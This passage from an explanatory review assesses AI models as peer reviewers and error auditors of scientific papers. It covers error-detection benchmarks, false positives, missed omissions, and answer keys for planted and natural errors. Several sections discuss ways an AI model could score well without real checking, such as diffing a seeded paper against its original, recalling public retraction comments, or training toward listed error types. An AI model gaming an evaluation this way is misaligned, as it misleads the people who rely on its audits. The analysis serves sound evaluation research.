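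Even the errors that do count add up over a whole review, with at least one wrong claim in 37.1% of the AI reviews and 64.2% of the human ones. An editor who acted on every AI review without checking it would be acting on a misreading of the paper in more than a third of cases. The 37.1% figure is for the matched Claude, while the sweep of 132 pairs is for the tuned version. King and Worthington checked the tuned version's citations. None of the 651 with a standard identifier was invented, and in a sample, 99 of the 100 uses that could be assessed fitted the point being made.

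None of the measures is recall, the share of existing errors that a review finds, because nobody knows which errors the 124 drafts contained. For example, one review might make eight sensible suggestions about a paper's framing, figures and literature, while another makes two remarks, one of which correctly points out that the treatment variable was coded backwards. Authors and editors might reasonably rate the longer review higher in six of the seven areas, but only the shorter one would keep a false result out of print. A judge with the manuscript would recognize the shorter review's value only if it could detect the coding error itself, and GPT-5.5 would not detect it if it tends to miss the same errors as Claude.

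### Objections and conflicting results

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects objections that other researchers raised within days of the paper appearing. The drafts were almost all quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a range extending to purely qualitative work. The editors may not have been experts in the subjects of the papers whose reviews they compared. A language model generated the dimensions of comparison, and nobody checked them against dimensions written by people. Dolan, by contrast, describes the seven areas as rapidPeer's own.

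The objection about dimensions weakens the result only slightly, because Claude also won the overall ranking, which does not depend on them. The objection about expertise is more serious. An editor from outside the field can recognize a well-organized review but may miss that its central criticism rests on a misunderstanding every specialist would spot. The three editors agreed with one another in 80% of cases and with GPT-5.5 in 87%, which suggests that they and the model applied similar criteria. But if none of them could assess the substance of a review, they could all agree and still be wrong about it.

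Two other comparisons from 2026, both cited by King and Worthington, used real journal submissions and reached opposite conclusions. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors of a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

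Both results could be right. One team looked at the points reviewers raised, while the other asked editors how good the reviews were, and a review can be well organized and pleasant to read but make fewer distinct points. The models could also explain some of the difference, since "ChatGPT" has referred to many models of very different ability. As King and Worthington describe the two comparisons, neither measured how many of the reviewers' objections were correct.

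### From a better reviewer to no reviewer

On the narrow question of planted methodological errors, the case for AI is strong enough to survive a fairer comparison. Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper, not one. If three reviewers each find 27% of the errors, independently, together they find

$$1 - 0.73^3 \approx 0.61,$$

or 61%, still far below the 96% of Opus 5.5. A journal would need about ten such reviewers to match it, and more if they tend to notice the same errors, as people with the same training probably do.

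King and Worthington's comparison supports giving Claude the referee's place, but it doesn't show that a journal can do without people, because human referees are themselves supervised. A referee's report goes to an editor, who can overrule it, and to the authors, who can point out errors, such as a claim that the paper lacks robustness tests when they are in section 5. Peer review relies on these checks to cope with experts who make a false claim about the paper in nearly two thirds of their reports. An unsupervised audit would also remove the people who catch the referee's mistakes, and none of these experiments tested the effect of doing that.

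Referees also help authors improve a draft and judge whether a journal should publish it, but rapidPeer asks its reviewers to do only the first. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, nor did they study editorial decisions. Turner had earlier proposed using AI for quality control while people judged novelty and feasibility. He now thinks that division of labor may have been too conservative for feedback to authors, but he still wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* similarly recommends that journals limit AI reviews to tasks they can validate, that authors have a right to respond, and that human reviewers keep responsibility for the final judgment.

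The other difficulty is that a single model reviewing every paper could miss the same error in all of them. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 papers share a subtle error, and that each paper has one human reviewer with a 27% chance of noticing it. The reviewers will catch it in about 54 papers, and the field will probably hear of the problem after the first few. If one model reviews all 10,000 papers and cannot detect the error, it will catch none, and nobody will have reason to look for it. This could happen even if the model has much higher recall than human reviewers on errors in general. According to EconoTimes, King and Worthington worry that widespread AI review could narrow the range of research perspectives and concentrate influence in a few AI companies. They did not measure either effect.

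Their policy options mostly keep people involved. In one, a journal publishes an official review prompt. Authors run it on their own paper, revise, and submit the resulting AI review with a letter explaining any remaining questions or disagreements. As Turner describes it, the editor reads these and a second AI review, generated from a prompt the journal keeps private, then calls in human reviewers for hard cases and makes the decision. The private prompt would help catch authors who had only learned to satisfy the public one. King and Worthington hope such changes could speed up publication and make reviewing less adversarial.

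Under this scheme, the authors check every finding, since they know the paper well and have every reason to point out a false one. Errors that the AI misses get no such check, because the authors did not notice them either and have no incentive to draw attention to a fatal error in their own paper. The editor's second AI review might find some of these errors, if a different prompt is enough to make the model look elsewhere.

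Supporters of unsupervised audits can reasonably reply that a human reviewer would miss most of these errors too. If a person finds 27% of errors and the model has already found 96%, having that person reread every cleared paper finds only about one more error in a hundred and takes nearly two hours per paper. For errors like those in the 2008 test, that is probably a poor use of a scarce expert. A human reader adds more when the errors are ones that models are bad at finding. If the model finds only 20% of some unlisted type and a person independently finds 27%, together they find 42%, more than double what the model finds alone. The value of adding a human reader to an AI audit thus depends on how common such errors are in real papers, which none of these experiments measured.

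The reply is much weaker as a reason to act on findings without checking them. The 27% figure measures how well people find errors in a paper when nobody tells them where to look. Checking a specific objection is a different and usually easier task, as Toda's experience with economic theory papers also suggests. For example, an editor can read section 5 to check whether it contains robustness tests.

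## Planted errors in psychology, astrophysics and machine learning papers

Litvak classified errors in experimental psychology into 62 types, from statistical slips to faulty causal inference, and planted ten errors in each of ten open-access papers. Models found the errors in his first version so easily that the scores were uninformative. He revised the errors over several rounds, partly by deleting text instead of altering it, and in doing so discovered some of the errors that models are bad at finding. On the final version, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30.

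Scores fell from near-perfect to 71 because of the errors Litvak chose. This is a reason for caution about any score on planted errors, including the 99% on CRED. Test builders can make such a test harder or easier, and they usually stop adjusting it when it separates the models available at the time.

### What no system caught

Pooling different systems helped a lot, catching 93 of the 100 errors. But the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking also made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, an average of 364 per paper, including duplicates. Running one model three times found no additional errors, so its misses were not just due to chance.

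All 11 systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently of one another, at the rates in the ranking, all 11 would have missed about one error in 6,500. The seven missed errors were all omissions, which Litvak had made by removing something from a paper.

From one paper, he removed the disclosures about pre-registration and a statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Researchers pre-register a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data. Together with a statement that nothing has been left out, this guards against p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that worked. Suppose a study measures ten unrelated outcomes and the treatment affects none of them. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one outcome looks significant is

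$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If the paper reports only that outcome, readers see a clean success. The deleted text would have given them some assurance that this had not happened.

After the deletion, the paper contains no false or contradictory sentences, so an auditor can notice the gap only by comparing the paper with what a psychology paper ought to contain. Many honest papers also lack the kind of statement that was deleted. The deletion takes away a reason to trust the study, and Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask the authors about unreported measures, but no system did. One could dispute that the deletion is an error, since the study is as sound as it was before.

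### Why missing text is hard to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on a much easier version of this task. Each model received an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and had to identify the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A very simple program can do this perfectly. The best model averaged 71% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and no model scored above 40% on the code. When the researchers added lines instead of removing them, the three models they tried scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

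Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. Each word $i$ has a vector $q_i$, called a query, and each word $j$ has a vector $k_j$, called a key. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}.$$

Attention is a weighted sum over the words in the text. A strange inserted sentence can receive a large weight, but a deleted sentence can't receive any because it has no keys.

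This is a hypothesis. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports it less than it may seem to, because a marker showing where text is missing would help any reader, whatever the mechanism. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters more in practice. A long paper with two deleted sentences is an extreme case, and a reviewer has no original to compare it with.

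The models in *AbsenceBench* date from early 2025, but the weakness has persisted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds it in models that check clinical notes without seeing the original. It also cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, which suggests that the problem is specific to machines. Journal referees may be less reliable than those physicians, since the referees missed most of the reporting deficiencies in the real trials mentioned earlier.

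Models do find some omissions. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from leading AI conferences and found that missing disclosures were among the easier types to detect. This may be because those conferences ask authors for such disclosures. If so, a checklist with questions such as "Does the paper say whether the study was pre-registered?" should help by giving models something specific to look for, but only for omissions that somebody has thought to list.

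### One prompt, three models

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, 177 in astrophysics preprints and 180 in machine learning preprints. They tested 12 systems, including Skepthical, which they built. Skepthical combines models from three companies and has separate modules that recompute numbers, check equations with computer algebra and read the cited papers.

The table shows the percentage of planted errors that some of the systems found. "Short" is the one-sentence request for a referee report, and "long" is a prompt of almost 6,000 words compiled from Skepthical's instructions. Claude Code is a version of Claude that can run programs and fetch papers. Here it uses Opus 4.7, the same model as in the plain Claude rows.

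| System | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, citations | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short | 60.5 | 22.2 | 63.9 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 36.7 | 9.3 | 43.9 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 11.9 | 4.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, long | 61.3 | 18.2 | 81.1 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 53.3 | 20.9 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
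| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Code, long | 61.0 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| Skepthical | 70.6 | 46.7 | 76.7 | 53.3 |

With the short prompt, the three leading models' detection rates differ by about 50 percentage points in both fields, mostly because some miss many more of the planted errors in mathematics and numbers. If two journals adopted AI review with the same one-sentence instructions but different models, one could find most of these errors and the other one in nine. The long prompt narrows the gap, mainly by improving the weaker models.

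The totals don't show what kinds of errors the systems found. A twelfth of the planted errors are cosmetic, such as "affect" for "effect" or a broken reference to a section, but each counts as much as reversing the conclusion of a cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues label the cosmetic errors "subtle", but the systems found 71% of them in the machine learning papers. In the same papers, they found 45% of the "clear" general errors, which include contradictions between the methods and the results. An auditor can therefore raise its score by proofreading well, even if it isn't much use for deciding whether a paper is right.

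### Citations and tools

Citation errors were the hardest type to find in astrophysics. One paper on planets quotes an earlier estimate that 14.3% of one group of stars have a cold giant planet, and the edit changed this to 16.5%. Nothing else in the paper contradicts the new number, so the auditor has to know the earlier work or look it up. Apart from Skepthical, no system found more than 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics.

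Claude Code could have looked up the cited papers, but its records show that it never fetched one. Skepthical automatically downloads them and gives them to a model with instructions to judge the claim from the attached text alone. It still found fewer than half of the citation errors. It checks at most 13 statements per article, and it usually missed an error because it never selected the altered statement.

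In machine learning, forced retrieval gave Skepthical no advantage. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt detected 18% of citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning, without reading any of the cited papers. Some of the machine learning errors were easier to detect, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that these easier errors account for about a quarter of the plain models' improvement, and they attribute the rest to the models' better knowledge of the machine learning literature. Testing an auditor only in machine learning would greatly overstate its ability to check citations in other fields.

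Tools also helped with arithmetic and algebra, but only when the model used them. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code with the long prompt wrote and ran 21 Python scripts. Its detection rate was 12 percentage points higher for numerical errors and 16 points higher for mathematical errors than that of plain Claude with the same prompt. With the short prompt, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than plain Claude (28.8% compared with 36.7%). On the machine learning papers, which contain fewer equations, tools made no significant difference.

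*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* covers a wider range of fields, eight in all, from econometrics to genomics. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in an open-source program called OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of the planted errors, and the pooled results of six models included 83.3%. Litvak cites the 71.6% as very similar to the 71 in Litvak's own test, but the two tests use different errors, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

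The results agree much less when broken down by type of error. In that wider test, the best system found 85% of errors in experimental design but only 47% of small edits to equations. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 found between 74% and 91% of mathematical errors, depending on the field and the prompt. The comparison is loose because the setups differ in several ways, but it gives reason to doubt general statements such as "AI is good at finding mathematical errors", since the detection rate depends on which equations the testers changed and how.

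### What false alarms do to a score

In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, most systems had low false-positive rates (the share of flags that were wrong) on the clean copies. In astrophysics, the rate was below 9% for every system except two small fine-tuned ones. Flags about mathematics were wrong much more often, with pooled rates for the stronger systems of 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

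These mathematics figures may be biased because Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which flags were false. It may have accepted some invalid objections of its own and rejected some valid ones from other systems. Nobody compared the false-positive verdicts with a human's.

Even a low rate of false flags can affect many reviews. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on the 15 clean machine learning papers, and 9 of them (13%) were false, an average of 0.6 per paper. If false flags fall on papers at random, about 55% of reviews ($e^{-0.6}$) would contain none, and about 45% would contain at least one.

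For *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark, domain experts wrote research texts and planted a few conceptual errors in each that look plausible and have serious consequences. GPT-5.4 had the best average recall, at 62%, but its score fell to 10% under a stricter rule that disqualifies a run for a single false positive. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under this rule, and the experts also rated its reviews highest overall.

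It doesn't take a wildly unreliable auditor to produce a fall like that. If false positives occur at random, at an average of $\lambda$ per text and regardless of how many errors the auditor finds, then

$$0.62 \times e^{-\lambda} = 0.10,$$

which gives $\lambda \approx 1.8$. Fewer than two false positives per text are enough.

GPT-5.4 is the better choice for an expert who checks every finding anyway. The strict rule is closer to an unsupervised audit. It is too harsh for some purposes, since a false complaint about a figure label does little damage, but ordinary recall is too generous for any purpose. People who use these systems also seem to care about precision. In the public trial of OpenAIReview described in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, false positives were the most common reason for a vote against a comment (109 of 283).

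### Errors written by models

Experts wrote the errors in *SciReview*, but models wrote most of those in the larger benchmarks because expert time is expensive. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* points out that the models that write the errors may share the biases of the models that look for them, so the test may contain mainly mistakes that are easy for models to find. Measured recall would then be too high.

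Audit results depend on which model planted the errors. Tu and colleagues had eight models plant errors and several models look for them. On average, the auditors found 62% of the errors planted by GPT-5 and 43% of those planted by Grok 4. An auditor's findings also tended to be more precise when the same model had planted the errors.

In *FLAWS* (2025), errors written by GPT-5 were harder to find than those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A DeepSeek model found 28% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's. A likely reason is that *FLAWS* discarded errors if a fresh copy of the model that wrote them judged them too easy or found them. Only 468 of GPT-5's 9,154 errors (about 5%) passed this and the other checks, compared with about a third of Gemini's.

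In *FLAWS*, the best model, again GPT-5, located only 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages. Because of the filter, this headline result mainly reflects performance on the hardest errors that models could devise in 2025, and is a poor guide to what share of ordinary mistakes GPT-5 would have found. *SciReview* also filtered its expert-written errors against several leading models, so its scores have the same limitation.

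Some planted errors are not actually errors, and an auditor that correctly ignores one is scored as having missed it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports a manual check of 40 planted errors, in which 33 were judged valid, 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous. In *FLAWS*, human checkers found that 90% of the errors planted by Gemini and 97% of those planted by GPT-5 were valid. Litvak spot-checked his 100 planted errors but did not verify them all by hand, and he says he is somewhat uneasy about this.

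### Answers marked by models

An LLM judge is given the record of the planted error, so it does not need to be able to find the error itself. In *FLAWS*, automatic scoring agreed with human annotators in 246 of 253 cases.

Zubeldia and colleagues had one team member judge the reviews of a single paper without knowing the judges' decisions or which system had written each review. The team member and the judges agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges credited an auditor with finding an error that the team member thought it had missed, which raised the detection rate for that paper from 31.1% to 34.8%.

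Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. When Zubeldia and colleagues recalculated the astrophysics scores without Google's judge and counted ties between the other two judges as misses, Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt fell from 9.3 percentage points to 2.6. They found no sign that judges favor auditors from their own company, but their test would not detect a preference shared by all three judges, perhaps for a certain style of criticism.

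Judging matches is thus a fairly minor weakness of these benchmarks. The matches in Litvak's benchmark are less certain than those in the others, since he checked only a few of them and had to replace early scoring methods that were too simple. Judges agree far less about *unplanted* objections, for which they have no answer key.

### Overfitting to an error taxonomy

An auditor overfits to an error taxonomy when it gets better at finding the listed types of error but not at finding errors in general. Training, the wording of prompts and checklists, or the choice of tool could cause this.

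The evidence on training comes from the two small fine-tuned systems that did badly on the clean copies. Both were open models given extra training on material from machine learning papers, and both found fewer than 3% of the planted errors in either field. One, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. This taught it to write like a referee but evidently not to find errors, though it had no error taxonomy to overfit to.

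Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on papers with planted errors from eight categories. On new papers with errors from the same categories, its F1 score rose from 42.0% to 60.2%, compared with 40.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. Gemini found more of the planted errors, 75.4% compared with 57.1%, but the trained model scored higher because 63.7% of its findings matched a planted error, compared with 27.3% of Gemini's.

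Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring penalizes the auditor for reporting natural errors. They still rewarded the model during training for findings that matched the planted errors, so it may have learned to ignore everything else.

When Zubeldia and colleagues ran this detector on the errors they had planted, it found 2.8% in machine learning, the field it was trained on, and 2.3% in astrophysics. The gain from training therefore didn't carry over to another set of planted errors. Overfitting to the eight error categories may be the cause, but the detector was also trained on single sections with about one error each, so it may instead have handled whole papers badly. Running the untrained Qwen3-14B on the same papers would help to settle this. If it found many more errors, the training made detection worse on these papers, and if it also found about 3%, the training didn't help.

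It is well established that models detect more errors of a given type when the prompt names that type. Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a 471-word prompt that mainly named their four types of error and gave a short example of each. Compared with the one-sentence request, it raised the detection rates of the three plain models by 8 to 16 percentage points in astrophysics and by 12 to 38 in machine learning. In astrophysics it also raised their false-positive rates from 1–9% to 17–27%, mostly because the models wrongly objected to the mathematics.

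The test cannot show whether such a prompt makes a model worse at finding errors that the prompt does not mention, because every planted error belonged to one of the four types. The broad "general" category provides slight evidence of this effect. In astrophysics, Claude, Gemini and Claude Code all found fewer general errors with the 471-word prompt than with the one-sentence request, and Gemini's rate fell from 27% to 11%. But GPT-5.5 improved slightly, and in machine learning only Claude got worse. A proper experiment would leave one type of error out of the prompt and measure how many errors of that type the model still finds.

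Skepthical itself may have benefited because its checks overlap with the errors planted in the test. Its numerical module looks for 11 kinds of discrepancy, including numbers that differ between the abstract and the body, percentages that do not add up to 100, and constants that change from one section to another. The list of planted numerical errors includes all of these. Some overlap is natural because the same team designed the system and the test, and the team fixed the system's design before collecting the papers.

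They also checked which part of Skepthical's reports contained each astrophysics detection. The numerical section contained 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical found, but the mathematical section contained only 7 of the 31 mathematical ones. Most of the rest came from a general reading of the paper. The match may therefore explain much of Skepthical's success with numerical errors, but it cannot explain the whole score.

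None of these experiments tests overfitting through the choice of tools, but simple statistics give a reason to expect it. Suppose ten tools each have a true recall of 60%, and a journal tests them independently on 100 errors. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, and the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the truth. The journal would pick a tool that scored about 67% or 68%, although its true recall is still 60%. For the same reason, Litvak warns against reading anything into small differences in his ranking.

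A larger test would reduce the effect of luck but not the bias towards whatever the test rewards. In Litvak's results, systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. Reviewer3 came last with 125 comments on the ten papers, while GPT-5.5 made 512 with extended reasoning and 704 without. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also found low recall for Reviewer3 and suggests that it is meant to report a few important problems instead of everything it can find. A journal that chose by recall alone would tend to get the tool that makes the most comments. The best choice can also depend on the test, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of the three leading models on the one-sentence prompt but did best under *SciReview*'s strict rule.

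The obvious remedy is to weight each type of error by how common it is in real papers. Litvak considers estimating this from the auditors' own results. If they catch 10% of the planted errors of some type and find three errors of that type in a sample of real papers, the sample probably contains about 30. This assumes that all three findings are correct and that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Litvak points out that the method also fails for types of error that no system can catch. For an omission like the missing pre-registration statement, the auditors would find none in the real papers and have caught none in the test, so the estimate would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

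## Real errors and benchmark contamination: the SPOT benchmark

Testers can avoid the doubts about planted errors by using real errors that the authors later acknowledged. The best-known collection of these is SPOT (Scientific Paper Error Detection), which *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced in May 2025. But the answers to such a test are public, and the answer key contains only the errors that someone noticed.

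### Errors that authors admitted

Son and colleagues started from two sources. WithdrarXiv is a dataset of 14,000 papers that their authors withdrew from the preprint server arXiv, with comments explaining why. PubPeer is a website where people post criticisms of published papers, usually anonymously.

GPT-4o discarded comments that did not point to a specific place in the paper, which left 1,855 withdrawn papers and 25,378 papers from PubPeer. It also discarded errors that a reader could not detect from the paper alone, such as an image that also appears in another article. Keeping only papers from 2024 onwards left 58 withdrawn papers and 215 from PubPeer.

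To confirm the errors, Son and colleagues kept a PubPeer criticism only if the paper's authors had replied and acknowledged the mistake, counting a withdrawal by the authors as an acknowledgement. Team members then checked that each error was still visible in the archived PDF, and a second group audited their work. This produced 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 had led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

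The errors are real, but their mix doesn't match that of the literature. SPOT has 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images and 18 inconsistencies in data, but only two errors in experimental setup. Son and colleagues removed some of the duplicated images because there were so many. SPOT includes only errors that an author has admitted, which probably skews the mix further, because identical images are hard to deny while complaints about a weak control group tend to end in dispute.

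### Scores from 2025

Ten models read the papers, including the figures, and listed the errors they found and their locations. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in recall, with 10.1%. These models are now far behind the best ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Each model read every paper eight times, and it rarely found the same error again. By a slightly different count, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single run, and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. If every error had had the same 18.4% chance in each run, four runs would have found

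$$1 - 0.816^4 \approx 0.56,$$

or 56%. The shortfall suggests that o3 had almost no chance of finding some of the errors, however often it tried.

These included duplicated images. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

Experts also read some of the models' reports closely. One mathematics paper had a gap in its core arguments, but both o3 and Gemini criticized only section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 objected that the recommended acid concentration was 0.006 to 0.016 but the experiment used 0.2. The recommended range was for the final mixture, and 0.2 was the concentration of the acid before it was added.

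### Newer models and similar tests

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey from September 2026, still cites the 2025 scores as evidence of a gap in AI's ability to verify research. Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model on all 91 errors.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's results on only the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), and the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 26 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper into segments, has the model examine each one at length, and then merges the reports.

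Jayaram and colleagues list these results next to the old 21.1% but warn that the two are not directly comparable, because their grader accepts any logically equivalent description of an error. The errors are also of a kind that o3 was already fairly good at finding. A fairer baseline is o3's 34.6% recall on the 48 SPOT cases that a reader can detect without the figures. The rise from 34.6% to 55.2% is still large for a year, though the sets of errors and the graders differ. Jayaram and colleagues do not report precision.

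Two other papers also collected natural errors. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, gathered 1,225 withdrawn papers whose authors had named the error, and tested five models on 245 of them, mostly in mathematics and physics. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 109 errors from 100 mathematics papers whose authors had mentioned the errors when they posted a new version. Their method rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and has a model check them one at a time.

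| Natural errors | Number | System | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, all | 91 errors | o3 | 21.1% |
| SPOT, detectable without figures | 48 cases | o3 | 34.6% |
| SPOT, proofs in mathematics and computer science | 29 errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% |
| SPOT, proofs in mathematics and computer science | 29 errors | PAT | 89.7% |
| Withdrawn papers | 245 papers | o3 | 48.2% |
| Corrected mathematics papers | 109 errors | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | about 60% |

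All of these models are older than Codex 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which found 96% to 99% of planted errors in economics and medicine. GPT-5.4 mini is also a small model. The table therefore doesn't show how much worse the best auditors do on natural errors than on planted ones. It also provides almost no evidence about empirical research, because most of the errors in the larger collections are in proofs and derivations.

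*Beyond Imitation* tested the same systems on planted and real errors. Its best system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of the most serious contradictions planted in AI conference papers, counting a contradiction as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. On Zhang and Abernethy's withdrawn papers, it caught 16.1% of the acknowledged errors, or 26.1% under a looser rule. The three other systems also did worse on the withdrawn papers.

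The planted errors may have been easier to find, since a model wrote them and they sometimes disrupted the flow of the text. But the change of subject could also explain part of the fall, because the systems were built for machine learning papers and the withdrawn papers are mostly in mathematics and physics. A cleaner comparison would test each auditor on both kinds of error in the same text, by planting errors in the withdrawn papers.

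### Incomplete answer keys

Son and colleagues treated SPOT's list of errors as complete and counted every other finding as a false positive. Suppose an auditor makes $n$ findings, of which $m$ match the answer key and $g$ are real errors that the key lacks. Then

$$\text{measured precision} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{actual precision} = \frac{m+g}{n}.$$

Measured precision can be much lower than true precision. Recall of 21.1% means that o3 found about 19 of the 91 errors in a typical run, and precision of 6.1% then implies about 315 findings, or nearly four per paper. Because the answer key has only 91 errors, an auditor that reported 315 findings, all correct, would have a measured precision of at most 29%.

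This doesn't mean o3's other findings were right. When experts checked what o3 and Gemini had reported in a few SPOT papers, they found just one real error that was missing from the key. Gemini had flagged a surface area given in square centimetres that should have been in square metres, a factor of 10,000. Finding only one such error supports the low score, although a few papers are weak evidence that the key is complete.

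Another check suggests that weaker models raise many false alarms. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models that anyone can download whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors of method. Each model reported such errors in most of the articles for which it gave a usable answer, and one reported them in nearly all. Thelwall looked at 30 articles and found plausible errors in two, both too complex to be sure about.

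In other studies, many findings that were not in an answer key have been real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) had no answer key, so experts checked 316 of an AI checker's findings and confirmed 263. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) tested a related task, finding limitations that a paper does not state. Of 100 outputs that matched nothing in its answer key, 27 were real limitations that nobody had recorded and 13 were factually wrong. Most of the rest were too specific to match or repeated something the paper already said. If the same share of o3's unmatched findings on SPOT, 27%, had been real errors, its actual precision would have been about 31%, five times the measured figure.

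Barkallah and colleagues therefore describe their measured precision on the corrected mathematics papers as a lower bound. They also built a small second test with a more complete answer key, using 16 AI-written proofs, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. On this test, GPT-5.5 with their method found 66% of the 24 errors at 77% precision. The more complete key is probably one reason for the high precision, but the model was also much stronger.

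Seeded tests share this problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges that its scoring counts finding an error already in the original as a false positive.

Answer keys for natural errors can be vague as well as incomplete. *Beyond Imitation* describes a paper that an author withdrew "due to a flaw in Lemma 9". The AI review raised doubts about the algorithm in Lemma 9, but the judge did not count this as a match. Judges can also accept an uncertain match. In an example from Zhang and Abernethy, the retraction comment was about equation 13, and the auditor had criticized an equation without giving its number. Gemini, acting as judge, called it "extremely likely" that this was equation 13.

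Such cases affect recall a great deal. With Gemini as the only judge, o3 found the acknowledged error in 80.4% of the withdrawn papers, and with o3 itself as the only judge, in 50.2%. The 48.2% in the table counts only papers where both judges agreed that o3 had found the error. Planted errors leave much less room for disagreement, because the tester has the exact original and altered text.

### How answers reach the model

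Contamination is the other weakness of tests on public errors. Suppose an author learns that a posted paper contains a false lemma and withdraws the paper with a comment that names the lemma. The comment appears on the paper's web page, where earlier versions usually remain available. The author may also post a corrected version, and if the error came up on PubPeer, there is a discussion there too.

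Companies that train language models collect text from the web, so all of this can end up in the training data. A later model may then criticize the lemma because its training data included statements that the lemma is wrong, without following the proof. Its report would look the same as one based on a real check. SPOT's data is another source of leakage, since it is on Hugging Face, a public website for datasets and models.

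An auditor with web access can look up the paper's title during the test and read the withdrawal comment, even if it hasn't already learned the answer.

A seeded paper has no comment pointing out the error, but it does have an unaltered original. A model that saw the original in training may recognize that a number or sentence has changed. An agent that downloads the original could use an ordinary file-comparison program to find every change, with no false positives and no knowledge of science. This comparison would be useless in a real audit, where the only version of the paper contains the error.

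Exposure to flawed papers during training could also lower a model's score. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that nothing in the collection mentions the retraction for 79% of them. A single AI model did nearly all the readings behind these figures, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools. A model trained on this collection would be trained on many false results presented as ordinary findings, which might make it less likely to flag them, though Gracia did not test this.

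### Measured evidence

Nobody seems to have measured how much contamination raises scores on natural errors. Thelwall's main experiment gives some idea of how well models remember retractions. Without web access, the three models had to say from the title and abstract whether each of 161 widely discussed articles had been retracted. All the retractions were old enough to be in the training data, but the models failed to recognize 82% to 88% of them. When they recognized one, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

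This is only partly reassuring, because the three models are much smaller than the leading ones, which may have memorized more, and a full paper might prompt recall that an abstract does not. But knowing that a paper was retracted is less useful than knowing which lemma failed.

A simple calculation shows how much memory could matter. If a model has learned the answers to a share $c$ of the errors and always reports those, and it finds a share $r$ of the rest by reading, its score is $s = c + (1-c)r$, so

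$$r = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

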